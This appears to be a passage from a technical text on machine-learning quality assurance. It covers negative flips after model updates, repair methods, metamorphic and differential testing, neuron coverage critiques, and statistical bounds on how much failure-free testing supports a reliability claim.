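N is the number of test cases, and the term in the sum is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Positive flips are errors that the new model corrects. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so a rise in accuracy can hide new errors. A rise from 90% to 92% could mean that 2% of cases became right and none became wrong, or that 9% became right and 7% became wrong.

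Flips occur even when the data stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, trained from different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If one copy was right in each disagreement, replacing either with the other would turn 5.2% of all answers from right to wrong, with no gain in accuracy. Such a swap can do harm where people work with the model. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors who know from experience when to trust a diagnostic model and may not notice that its replacement fails on different cases.

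Language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates between open models. Every update raised average accuracy, but on one set of programming problems, of which the old models had solved between 43 and 125, each new model failed 10 to 17 that its predecessor had solved. Sheng and Lu's flip rate is a share of the cases the old model got right, not of all cases, so it is higher than Yan and colleagues' rate for the same update, and the 5.2% above would become 6.6%.

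The choice of denominator can mislead even the people reporting the result. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had language models grade search results and changed only the model version. They describe the flip rate as the share of the older model's correct grades that the newer model got wrong. It was 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, and 28.0% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. But in the GPT update, agreement with human graders fell from about 58% to 37%, which is more than losing 28.0% of the correct grades could explain. The figure must therefore be a share of all grades, which means the newer model lost about half of its predecessor's correct grades. With more structured instructions, the same update raised average agreement but still had a flip rate of 11.5%.

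### Training a new version to keep old answers

Copying the old model would bring the flip rate to zero, but it would also keep every old error. Yan and colleagues therefore train the new model to imitate the old one mainly where the old one was right, a method they call focal distillation. They add a penalty to the usual loss:

Σ [α + β · 1(old model right on xᵢ)] · D(new(xᵢ), old(xᵢ))

D measures how far apart the two models' outputs are, α is the basic weight on every training example, and β is the extra weight on examples that the old model got right. On ImageNet, this method reduced the flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many models, for both the old and the new version, reduced the flip rate to 1.70%, but each version needed about 16 times as many parameters.

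Focal distillation did much less when the task itself grew. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) trained an old model on half of ImageNet's classes and a new one on all of them. Without any countermeasure, 9.15% of old-class images went from right to wrong, and 7.55% still did with the better version of focal distillation. They argue that new classes cause these flips by shrinking the margin, the lead that the correct class's score has over the next highest. During training they add a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes, so the model has to learn larger margins for the old ones, and they remove the bonus afterwards. They also train the new model to imitate both the old model and a separately trained new one. This reduced flips to 6.09%, about one old-class image in 16, with no loss of overall accuracy.

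### Repairing a trained model

The usual repair, retraining with added examples of the failure, resets millions of parameters, so the result often differs from what the developers wanted. Japan's Engineerable AI project, led by Fuyuki Ishikawa of the National Institute of Informatics, has tried to make repairs more precise. The steps appear in a 2023 announcement by the institute, Kyushu University and JST, which funded the project:

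1. Sort the errors by type, such as "pedestrian mistaken for a motorcyclist" or "train mistaken for a bus".
2. For each type, find the parameters most responsible.
3. Search for new values of those parameters that correct the errors.
4. Merge the repairs for different types, giving priority to the more dangerous errors.

*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes the second and third steps in detail. For each weight, the tool calculates how strongly the loss responds to it and how much signal passes through it. It selects weights that rank high on both measures for images the model gets wrong, then drops those that also rank high on both for images the model gets right. A search then tries many combinations of new values for the remaining weights. A combination's score rises for each image it corrects and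 falls for each image the model used to get right but now gets wrong.

The project tested its merging method on a safety benchmark developed with car makers, which sorts 12 types of error into three levels of risk. The announcement reports that the method could repair several types together, but gives no scores. A more independent study by You and colleagues compared 16 repair methods, including several from the project, on five image datasets and measured the side effects.

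| What the method adjusts | Share of faults fixed | Flips, as a share of all test cases |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Chosen layers | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Chosen neurons | 7.32% | 1.72% |

These averages are only roughly comparable, because some methods did not work on every dataset. Even so, editing a few neurons caused nearly as many flips as adjusting the whole model and fixed half as many faults. Evidently, keeping a change to the weights small does not guarantee that behaviour will change little.

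The fix rate is a percentage of the model's errors, while the flip rate is a percentage of all the images, which makes the repairs look better than they were. NeuRecover, one of the project's methods, searches a model's training history for a point at which it classified a failed image correctly, then compares the two versions to choose which weights to edit. On 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, it fixed 6.87% of the faults and had a flip rate of 1.37%. But the model had made only about 689 errors, so NeuRecover fixed about 47 images and broke about 68. The project's merging method, DISTRREP, had flip rates between 0.75% and 2.97% and was among the worst for overall accuracy. That may be acceptable if it removes the most dangerous errors, which the method prioritizes, but accuracy alone isn't enough to judge that. DeepRepair, from the Kyushu team, retrains on images restyled to resemble the failures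 and did better, with an average flip rate of 0.48%.

Of the 63 working combinations of repair method and dataset, only 11 fixed more than 5% of faults without lowering accuracy. Results were also worse on larger networks. The Apricot method fixed over 70% of faults in a small network that reads digits but 2.62% in a larger network, and it cut the accuracy of the largest by more than ten percent. One layer-level method also worsened a measure of racial fairness on face images by 44%. Letting the original and repaired models vote reduced such side effects but requires running both.

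Nakagawa and colleagues tested whether a model could be repaired without flips, where a previously correct answer becomes wrong. They used Fujitsu's collection of 10,186 car images and tried 66 combinations of the repair tool's settings, ten times each. For partly hidden cars, they could preserve overall accuracy but not every correct answer. For front and rear views, they found settings that caused no flips, but the improvement was small. When they required no flips in either the training or the test data, the tool typically repaired one image or none. They selected the settings with the fewest flips on the test images, so results on new images would probably be worse.

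Some methods can prove that a repair meets a stated requirement. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes algorithms that make provably minimal changes to a network's weights to meet requirements on single inputs or regions of inputs. The proof does not cover changes in the network's predictions on other inputs.

### Regression tests and earlier evidence

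In software, a regression is the loss of something that used to work, and regression tests check for it after each change. For a written program, engineers can often rerun only the tests that involve the changed code and whatever depends on it. Retraining can change every weight in a model, so the team has to rerun every test and compare the two versions case by case. Sculley and colleagues recommend measuring slices of the data separately. The team could then see, for example, that most of the cases where the result changed involve wheelchair users.

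Test data must not be used to develop or repair a model, but You et al. found that the evaluations of some repair methods had broken this rule. A team also needs to know how many old answers retraining alone makes wrong. If it adds wheelchair images to the training data and 5% of the model's old answers become wrong, the images may have little to do with it, since Yan et al. saw a similar rate after changing only the random starting point. Retraining once without the new images would give a baseline.

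Test results for the old version do place a limit on the new one. The new model's errors consist of old errors that remain plus the negative flips, so under the same conditions

new error rate ≤ old error rate + NFR.

If the old model misclassified 5% of images and the flip rate is 1%, the new one misclassifies at most 6%. This limit is nearly useless for rare and dangerous errors. If field records show that the old detector missed one pedestrian in 10,000, a flip rate of 1% means the new one could miss about one in 100. To keep the old claim, the team would have to show that flips are about as rare as one in 10,000, which could take as much testing as the original claim did. The team would also need new evidence of robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", in which an update loses robustness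 that the old model had.

### What restores some locality

"Changing Anything Changes Everything" applies within a model and between connected models, so engineers can limit its effects by choosing which models to connect. If one model detects pedestrians and an entirely separate one reads road signs, retraining the sign reader does not change the pedestrian detector. Sculley and colleagues suggest isolating models where a problem divides naturally. When an input signal keeps changing, they suggest using a frozen copy until somebody has checked the new version. The copy may go out of date, and maintaining several versions costs money.

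Freezing part of a network gives only limited protection. Ricci and colleagues took a pretrained image network and trained only its last layer, first on half of the classes in CIFAR-100 and then on all of them. The flip rate was still 7.08%, which their method reduced to 3.26%. The frozen layers still produced the same features for each image, but the last layer compares the scores of all classes, so a new class can outscore an old one. *Beyond Learning* (2026) proposes transplanting inner layers, rather than retraining, to restore abilities that a language model lost in an update. This approach assumes that the computation for a task is concentrated in a few layers.

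A stable interface between models is useful but doesn't preserve their answers. Image search systems store a list of numbers for each picture, and backward-compatible training keeps a new model's numbers comparable with the stored ones. When Yan and colleagues tried this training, flips fell only from 6.44% to 6.39%. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) tries to preserve the answers themselves by interpolating between the weights of the old and new models. Most backward-compatible training methods also need access to the old model, which owners often restrict, according to *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026).

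Version control lets a team restore an old model exactly if it has stored the weights, the data and the settings. But restoring the old model loses everything the update improved. Sheng and Lu tried a compromise, sending the old model only the 10% of requests that seemed most likely to flip. In one of the three trials they single out, accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The other two showed no clear gain, because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. They chose the warning signals after seeing the results, so a team using this method would first have to find a reliable signal for its own update.

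## Testing when the right answer is not known

Some programs are written to find answers that nobody knows yet. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if it has no test oracle, or if working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. She also observed that a tester can often tell that an output is wrong without knowing the right one. Most ways of testing a learned component without labels depend on this.

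For a learned component the oracle is usually a set of labels, which can be difficult and slow to produce. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of malware detection, where even a security professional has trouble judging a program without running it, and running each one in a sealed environment is slow. Sometimes several labels are defensible. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) mentions a task in which a model must name the relation between "David Bowie" and "Space Oddity", where "singer" and "author" are both good answers. New inputs, such as scenes from a city where a self-driving car has never driven, have no labels.

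Even when the test input has a label, a single test shows less about a learned model than about a written program. One wrong output proves that a sine routine has a bug, but a detector that must find 99% of pedestrians can miss one and still meet its requirement. *Quality Assurance Challenges for Machine Learning Software Applications* (Al Alamin and Uddin, 2021) notes that developers judge a model's performance as a whole and not on a specific input, which makes it hard to design an oracle.

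### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing checks two or more outputs against each other instead of checking one against a known answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits the idea to the software engineer T. Y. Chen. A tester works in four steps:

1. Choose an input.
2. Change it in a way that has a known effect on the right answer.
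3. Run the program on both versions.
4. Check that the two outputs are related as expected.

A metamorphic relation is a relation that should hold between a program's outputs for related inputs. For example, a sine routine should satisfy sin(π − x) = sin(x). Suppose a programmer used only the first two terms of the Taylor series, x − x³/6. The routine would return 0.833 for x = 1 and 0.505 for x = π − 1. These outputs should be equal, so the tester can tell that the routine is wrong without knowing that sin(1) is 0.841.

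Some incorrect routines also satisfy the relation. A routine that returns twice the sine passes for every x, and so does one that always returns zero. A second relation, sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, catches both, because the sum is 4 for the first routine and 0 for the second. Testers therefore look for several relations that catch different kinds of bugs.

In 2018 Yuchi Tian and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars with a tool called DeepTest. They altered road images, for example by rotating them, blurring them, or adding rain or fog, and compared a model's steering angles before and after. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepTest as using a greedy search to combine image changes that activate more of the network. Tian and colleagues reported thousands of errors in three of the best models from a self-driving competition held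 by Udacity, an online education company.

Most of these "errors" were broken relations, so the count is meaningful only if the relation is valid. The steering angle need not be exactly the same in fog, so a tester has to choose how much change to allow. A tolerance of 1° may flag harmless corrections as errors, while a tolerance of 10° may miss steering that takes a car out of its lane. Some changes to an image also alter the right answer. Rotating it changes where the road seems to lead. If fog hides the road, no steering angle is correct, and a careful driver would brake. A later tool, DeepRoad, produced its weather scenes with a network trained to generate realistic images, according to *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019). More realistic fog makes a better test, but the tester still has to decide what the car should do in it.

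Language models have the same difficulty. The 2026 survey suggests that replacing a word with a synonym should not change a model's judgement of whether a text is positive or negative. But replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" in "the hotel felt cheap" turns a complaint into something close to praise, so a model is right to change its answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* checked 967 broken relations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. The false alarms came most often from the change to the input.

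Ordinary labelled tests found more faults overall in that study, but the metamorphic tests found some that the labelled data missed, "at zero human cost". Running the tests needs no labels, but that phrase overlooks the work of separating real faults from false alarms, which made up nearly four in ten of the alarms checked.

### Differential testing

Differential testing runs several programs on the same input and checks whether their outputs differ. It has long been used on ordinary software, where independently written programs that do the same job should produce the same output. DeepXplore, a tool by Pei and colleagues, applies it to neural networks and searches for inputs on which their outputs differ.

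The search starts from an unlabelled image that all the models put in the same class, such as a red car. It then picks one model, j, to push away from the others and repeatedly changes the image x to increase

Σ Fᵢ(x)[c] − λ₁ Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ fₙ(x), with the sum over all i ≠ j.

Fᵢ(x)[c] is model i's confidence that the image belongs to the original class c. The first two terms therefore preserve the other models' answers while lowering model j's confidence in the same answer. The last term, fₙ(x), is the output of a neuron that earlier tests have not activated, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the aims. Because a neural network is differentiable, the tool can calculate how each pixel affects the total and adjust the pixels accordingly. The user can add constraints, such as allowing only the lighting to change.

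Pei and colleagues tested 15 models trained on five datasets and found thousands of wrong answers, at an average rate of one per second on a laptop. In one case, a driving model correctly turned left on a bend, but when given a slightly darker copy of the same image, it turned right, into the guardrail.

A disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, and sometimes none is, as when one car passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right. A more serious limit is that models can share an error. Yan and colleagues' two copies of ResNet-152, for example, disagreed on only 10.4% of images, although each was wrong on 21.7%. They therefore gave the same wrong answer on at least 11.3% of images, so comparing them would have missed more than half of each copy's errors. Models with different designs and training data may share fewer errors, but models trained on the same labels can inherit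 the same mistakes.

Comparing models can also show how good the tests are. In mutation testing, developers deliberately damage a program and check whether their tests notice. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) did this with 101 faulty versions of an image classifier, made by a tool that imitates common developer mistakes. The standard test images exposed 44 of them. A set of slightly altered images, chosen so that the original model's answers stayed the same, exposed 46. More than half of the faulty versions passed each set, though some of the faults may have been too mild to matter.

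### Search-based testing

Dangerous situations may be too rare to find by random testing. If one simulated road scene in a million ends in a collision, 10,000 random scenes have only about a 1% chance of including a collision. Search-based testing uses an optimiser to look for failures, guided by a score for how close each run came to failing.

For an emergency braking system, the score could be the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian during a scene. The optimiser varies the pedestrian's speed, when the pedestrian steps out and how thick the fog is. It runs some scenes, keeps those with the smallest gaps, changes them slightly and runs them again. Nobody has to label the camera images, because a collision counts as a failure whatever the perception network's output was. The search can therefore test the kind of whole-vehicle requirement that Seshia proposes.

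The score can still be misleading, because an optimiser that only shrinks the gap may produce a scenario in which a pedestrian runs into the side of a parked car, which no braking system could prevent. The optimiser also can't find anything outside the range the tester sets.

When a network has no simulator to supply the score, one popular method favours inputs that activate parts of the network that earlier tests left inactive. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, measured how much this guidance helped in finding altered texts that make language models fail. The gain was small, reported as 4.56% in the abstract and 3.35% in the introduction.

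### Neuron coverage

This guidance comes from neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced in DeepXplore as a counterpart to code coverage. For a set of tests T and a threshold t,

NC(T, t) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (total number of neurons).

Here out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, often rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which one input has a coverage of 4/6 (67%) with a threshold of 0, but only 1/6 (17%) with a threshold of 0.75.

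Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because the same few lines of code run on every input. For most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, one random input reached 100% code coverage but less than 10% neuron coverage. DeepXplore's inputs covered about a third more neurons than the same number of random images did. Pei and colleagues assumed that each neuron detects something like a rule, so tests that don't activate some neurons would leave rules unchecked.

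The paper illustrates the danger of low coverage with a network that sorts images into cars and faces and mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car. Few random images would activate the "nose" and "red" neurons together, and neuron coverage doesn't require any test to do so. Tests can reach full coverage without a clown, because an ordinary face activates "nose" and a red car activates "red".

Full coverage can also be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons, and it reports further failures found after coverage had reached 100%. A measure that can be nearly complete after 25 tests is a poor guide to when testing should stop. Pei and colleagues' figure of under 10% is consistent with these results because they used one input and different networks.

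### Does higher coverage find more faults?

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) challenged the evidence that coverage measures are useful for testing neural networks. Most of that evidence came from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Coverage measures divide a network's behaviour into many small regions, and Li and colleagues found adversarial examples spread throughout these regions, while natural inputs were sparse. A search for adversarial examples will therefore find failures in almost any region. Li and colleagues argued that this search, rather than high coverage, probably explained the earlier successes.

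According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), Li and colleagues found no correlation, in experiments with natural inputs, between a test set's coverage and the number of inputs that the model misclassified. They described their work as a preliminary exploration in a short paper, so it raised a serious doubt but did not settle the matter.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this doubt on a larger scale. They took two standard methods for producing adversarial examples and added a term that rewards more even activation across each layer, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets, with more than 200,000 images in total, for six models that classified images and two that steered a car. They then calculated how coverage correlated with three qualities of a test set.

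| Quality | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds failures | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Contains natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Leads to a balanced range of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Raising coverage thus often made the tests worse. This may be partly because the optimiser had two objectives, and optimising for coverage limited how well it could cause failures. If so, the result is weaker evidence about coverage in general, but it still applies to testers who use coverage as a target, since they face the same trade-off. The failures were again adversarial examples, so the study provides less evidence about mistakes on natural images.

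The second item in the table deserves more attention than it usually gets in this dispute. A failure on an image that no camera would record may be of little use to a car maker. If coverage pushes a search towards unnatural images, it also adds false alarms to metamorphic testing, because people may no longer agree on what the images show.

According to the 2022 study of person detection, Dong and colleagues found no link between coverage and robustness, meaning resistance to small changes in the input. Models with high coverage were not necessarily robust, and retraining that raised coverage did not necessarily make them more so. The coverage measures correlated with one another, which suggests that they share a weakness, so their agreement adds little evidence.

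### Replies and refined criteria

Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call neuron coverage useless, and they point out that researchers had already reported a low correlation with faults for ordinary code coverage too. Code coverage is still useful because it shows which lines no test has run, and a test can't expose a fault in a line it doesn't run. A neuron that stays inactive in every test might similarly point to missing data, but a tester usually can't tell what the neuron detects or whether it matters.

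Coverage-guided searches may also find different faults. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) discusses an earlier comparison in which such a search was less effective than following the model's gradients to a failure. But retraining on examples from the gradient method did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided search had found. A team could therefore have reason to run both, even if one finds more faults.

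Another reply measures coverage of the data instead of the network. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) compares the combinations of values present in two datasets. If a pedestrian detector's test set included wheelchair users in fog but its training set showed them only in clear weather, the method would report wheelchair users in fog as missing from the training set. The paper claims that its results "clearly falsify" Li and colleagues' experiments with natural inputs. That claim is too strong, because Li and colleagues criticised neuron coverage, and the success of a data coverage measure cannot refute them. The data measure is still more practical for developers, because they can see which images to collect from a missing combination but not from an inactive neuron.

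Most researchers who kept to neurons made the criteria finer:

- **K-multisection coverage** takes the range of each neuron's output on the training data, divides it into k intervals and counts how many of the intervals the tests reach. Where each test gives one value per neuron, full coverage with k = 100 takes at least 100 tests.
- **Boundary coverage** counts outputs above or below the range in the training data, so it rewards unusual inputs.
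- **Sign-sign coverage**, from *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), looks for two inputs between which only one neuron in a layer changes sign and a neuron in the next layer changes sign as well. It adapts a strict criterion for safety-critical software, which requires tests to show that each condition can affect a decision independently.

Sign-sign coverage comes closest to testing how parts of a network influence each other, but it has to compare tests in pairs. Ren and colleagues left it out of their study of language models because they calculated that the computation grows with the square of both the number of tests and the number of neurons.

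### Results from 2026

Kim and colleagues examined Neural Coverage (NLC), a 2023 criterion that measures how widely neurons' outputs vary, both individually and together. Its designers wanted to avoid arbitrary thresholds, but without them, adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the original two tests.

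To remedy this, the designers ignored any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In the example, running the +10 and −10 tests first gives a score of 100, because the +5 and −5 tests are then ignored. Running the +5 and −5 tests first gives 25, and the other pair then raises it to only 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that changing the order alone could lower the score by up to 10.42%. They also found that the last layer of the network supplied more than 89% of the total score. NLC also has no upper limit, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

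Ren and colleagues tested seven coverage criteria, including NLC, on language models ranging from BERT (2018) to a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 (2023). To find out whether coverage responds to errors or merely to new inputs, they took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of the set. In one, small changes such as "How" to "Htow" left the model's answers correct. In the other, equally small changes such as "medicine" to "medicwne" made the answers wrong.

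Adding either version raised coverage on most of the criteria, but the texts that caused errors raised it by only 0.32% more than the harmless ones. For the models built like GPT, for example, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless texts and 22.1 points with the texts that caused errors. A tester who saw a 22-point rise could tell that the texts were new to the model, but could tell almost nothing about whether it had failed on them.

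Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets containing a small sample of those texts and many slightly altered copies. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, the coverage criteria ranked the sets in the expected order. They also usually scored tests drawn from two classes higher than the same number drawn from one.

Kim and colleagues dispute the first comparison's assumption that noisy copies of the same images are repetitive. They found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images could produce activation patterns close to those of a test set of 10,000, so copies that look repetitive to a person may not produce repetitive activations in the network. The comparison between classes doesn't depend on this assumption and is better evidence. But a team with labelled data can count the classes directly, without access to neurons.

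The largest model in the study is small and old by the standards of late 2026, so nobody can infer from it how the criteria would behave on current leading models. Measuring them takes more computation as models grow, and outsiders cannot measure them at all on a model with private weights. Kim and colleagues add that the field still lacks a comprehensive benchmark of real faults. Until one exists, researchers have to judge coverage by adversarial examples or artificial damage, which may not resemble the faults that developers introduce.

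### What a passed test suite supports

Suppose a pedestrian detector passes 10,000 tests that each add fog to a clear photograph and check that the answer stays the same. The team has learned that this version is stable for those photographs and that kind of fog. If the team made all the foggy images from 100 photographs, it has evidence from only 100 scenes. The detector also passes a test if it misses the same pedestrian in both the clear and the foggy picture.

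A high coverage score does not justify extending the fog result to untested scenes the way the written threshold justified using one test at 95°C for every temperature above it. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* points out that adversarial examples occur throughout the regions that coverage criteria treat as alike.

A single confirmed failure proves that the detector can go wrong, but a total is harder to interpret because 500 failures may have one cause, such as poor performance in low light. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) therefore groups similar failures and treats each group as one fault. A total can also misrepresent the risk. If an optimiser chose 1,000 simulated runs because they were dangerous, 50 collisions in those runs don't mean that 5% of journeys would end in a collision. For the same reason, a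 search that finds no collision doesn't measure the risk.

Each method can catch some errors that another misses. Labelled tests expose wrong answers that stay the same when fog is added, which fog tests miss. A fog test can expose an error that several models share, which comparing the models would miss. After retraining, the team can rerun the same 10,000 fog tests without paying for new labels.

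## How much test and field evidence is enough

To estimate a failure rate, a team has to draw its tests at random from the conditions of real use, because a search for collisions doesn't measure how often they happen. A system that passes all of these tests may still fail occasionally, and the number of tests determines how low a failure rate the team can claim.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants a test so long that a system this bad, or worse, would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence level:

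(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

The inequality reverses in the second step because ln(1 − p) is negative. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is about −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. To show that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, a team needs 2,995 trials without a miss.

The 95% means that a detector missing one pedestrian in 1,000 would fail the test 95% of the time. The chance that a passing detector is good enough also depends on how likely it was to be good before the test, so that chance isn't necessarily 95%.

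A test plan that allows one miss needs about 4,740 trials, and the team has to choose its plan in advance. If the team plans for 2,995 trials without a miss and extends the test to 4,740 only after a miss, a detector that misses exactly one pedestrian in 1,000 will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

For a system that runs continuously, test evidence is measured in hours instead of trials. Civil aviation often requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft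 over 30 years.

### The same limit for written software

The bound does not depend on how developers built the system. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined three ways engineers hoped to get around the bound for written programs.

The first was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where test time rose nearly twelvefold while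 the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. Testing tends to expose the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

Running tests faster than real time helps only slow systems. A flight control program reads its inputs about ten times a second and already uses much of the computer's capacity, which leaves little room to speed up its tests. Somebody also has to work out whether each test result is right.

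The third idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program, they found that versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. For a highly reliable system, nobody can test the assumption of independence directly. Butler and Finelli point out that if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a team could test for 100 years and probably never see it happen.

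Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. It would need a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of surviving another billion. An observer who wants to claim much more than the testing shows has to start with strong beliefs and good reasons for them.

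One response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that set the lowest failure rate assumed for critical software at one in 10,000 demands, a claim that about 30,000 trials without a failure can support. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further reliability the system needs.

### Where prior confidence can come from

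Besides testing, engineers can draw prior confidence in written software from a proof that the design has certain properties, from the design's simplicity, or from the long record of a predecessor they have changed only slightly. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that these would be enough, partly because the formal description behind a proof may not match reality. A development method's record is also weaker evidence than companies tend to assume. If an observer knows only that a method succeeded in all n of its past projects, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes still leave a one in twelve chance of failure.

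Teams that train models mostly lack even these sources. They have no complete specification to prove the model against, and because of entanglement, a small change to the data can change the product a lot. A good record for the training pipeline is weak evidence too, since D'Amour and colleagues found that models from the same pipeline with nearly identical scores behaved differently in stress tests. One advantage of learned components is that a perception network can often process recorded images much faster than a car collects them. Testing is then limited by the supply of labelled images that represent real driving.

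Hand-written software around a learned component can justify some of the confidence engineers place in the whole system. If a simple program can stop the car whenever the learned planner produces a dangerous plan, engineers can verify that program by conventional means and count the result as prior evidence about the whole vehicle.

### When a trial is worth less than a trial

The bound assumes that trials are independent and come from real use, that the system stays the same, and that someone can tell when a trial has failed.

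Video frames can easily fail to be independent. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames cover only 100 seconds, perhaps of one pedestrian on one street. If the detector either catches or misses the pedestrian in all 30 frames of a given second, the team has 100 independent trials at most and can claim only a miss rate below 3%, instead of below 0.1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for such correlation by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that one failure is directly followed by another.

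Recognising a failure can be hard even with complete records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have been unnecessary, so analysts have to simulate what would have happened without it. The monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by failing to brake. Salako and Muhammad found that when logs don't record which type of failure occurred, claims based on them can be dangerously optimistic even if the assessor tries to be cautious.

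The assumption fails most clearly when the system changes. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a fix may introduce a new fault, so only a long failure-free run after it can give high confidence that the program is as reliable as it was before. Retraining a model raises the same doubt about every one of its outputs.

### Distribution shift

Tests represent real use only if the two have the same distribution, meaning that each kind of input, with its right answer, is equally common in both. A difference between them is called a distribution shift, and it can make test results misleading. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night. If 5% of the test cases are at night, the detector's measured miss rate is about 0.2%. In a taxi service that encounters 40% of its pedestrians at night, the same detector would miss nearly 0.9%.

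A team that knows both proportions can correct this by reweighting the results, but reweighting doesn't help with conditions missing from the tests or differences the team hasn't noticed.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) shows how much an unnoticed difference between test sets can affect measured accuracy. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected candidate photographs from the same website and asked online workers which ones showed a given class. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the version designed to match the original most closely. Chance would account for less than one point of that drop in a set of 10,000 images.

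The choice of images is a more likely cause of the drop in accuracy on the new test set than years of reuse, during which researchers might have tuned their models to the old test images. When Recht and colleagues kept only photographs that nearly all the workers had matched to the class, accuracy was slightly higher than on the original test set. Tuning would have made the newest models lose the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking of models stayed nearly the same.

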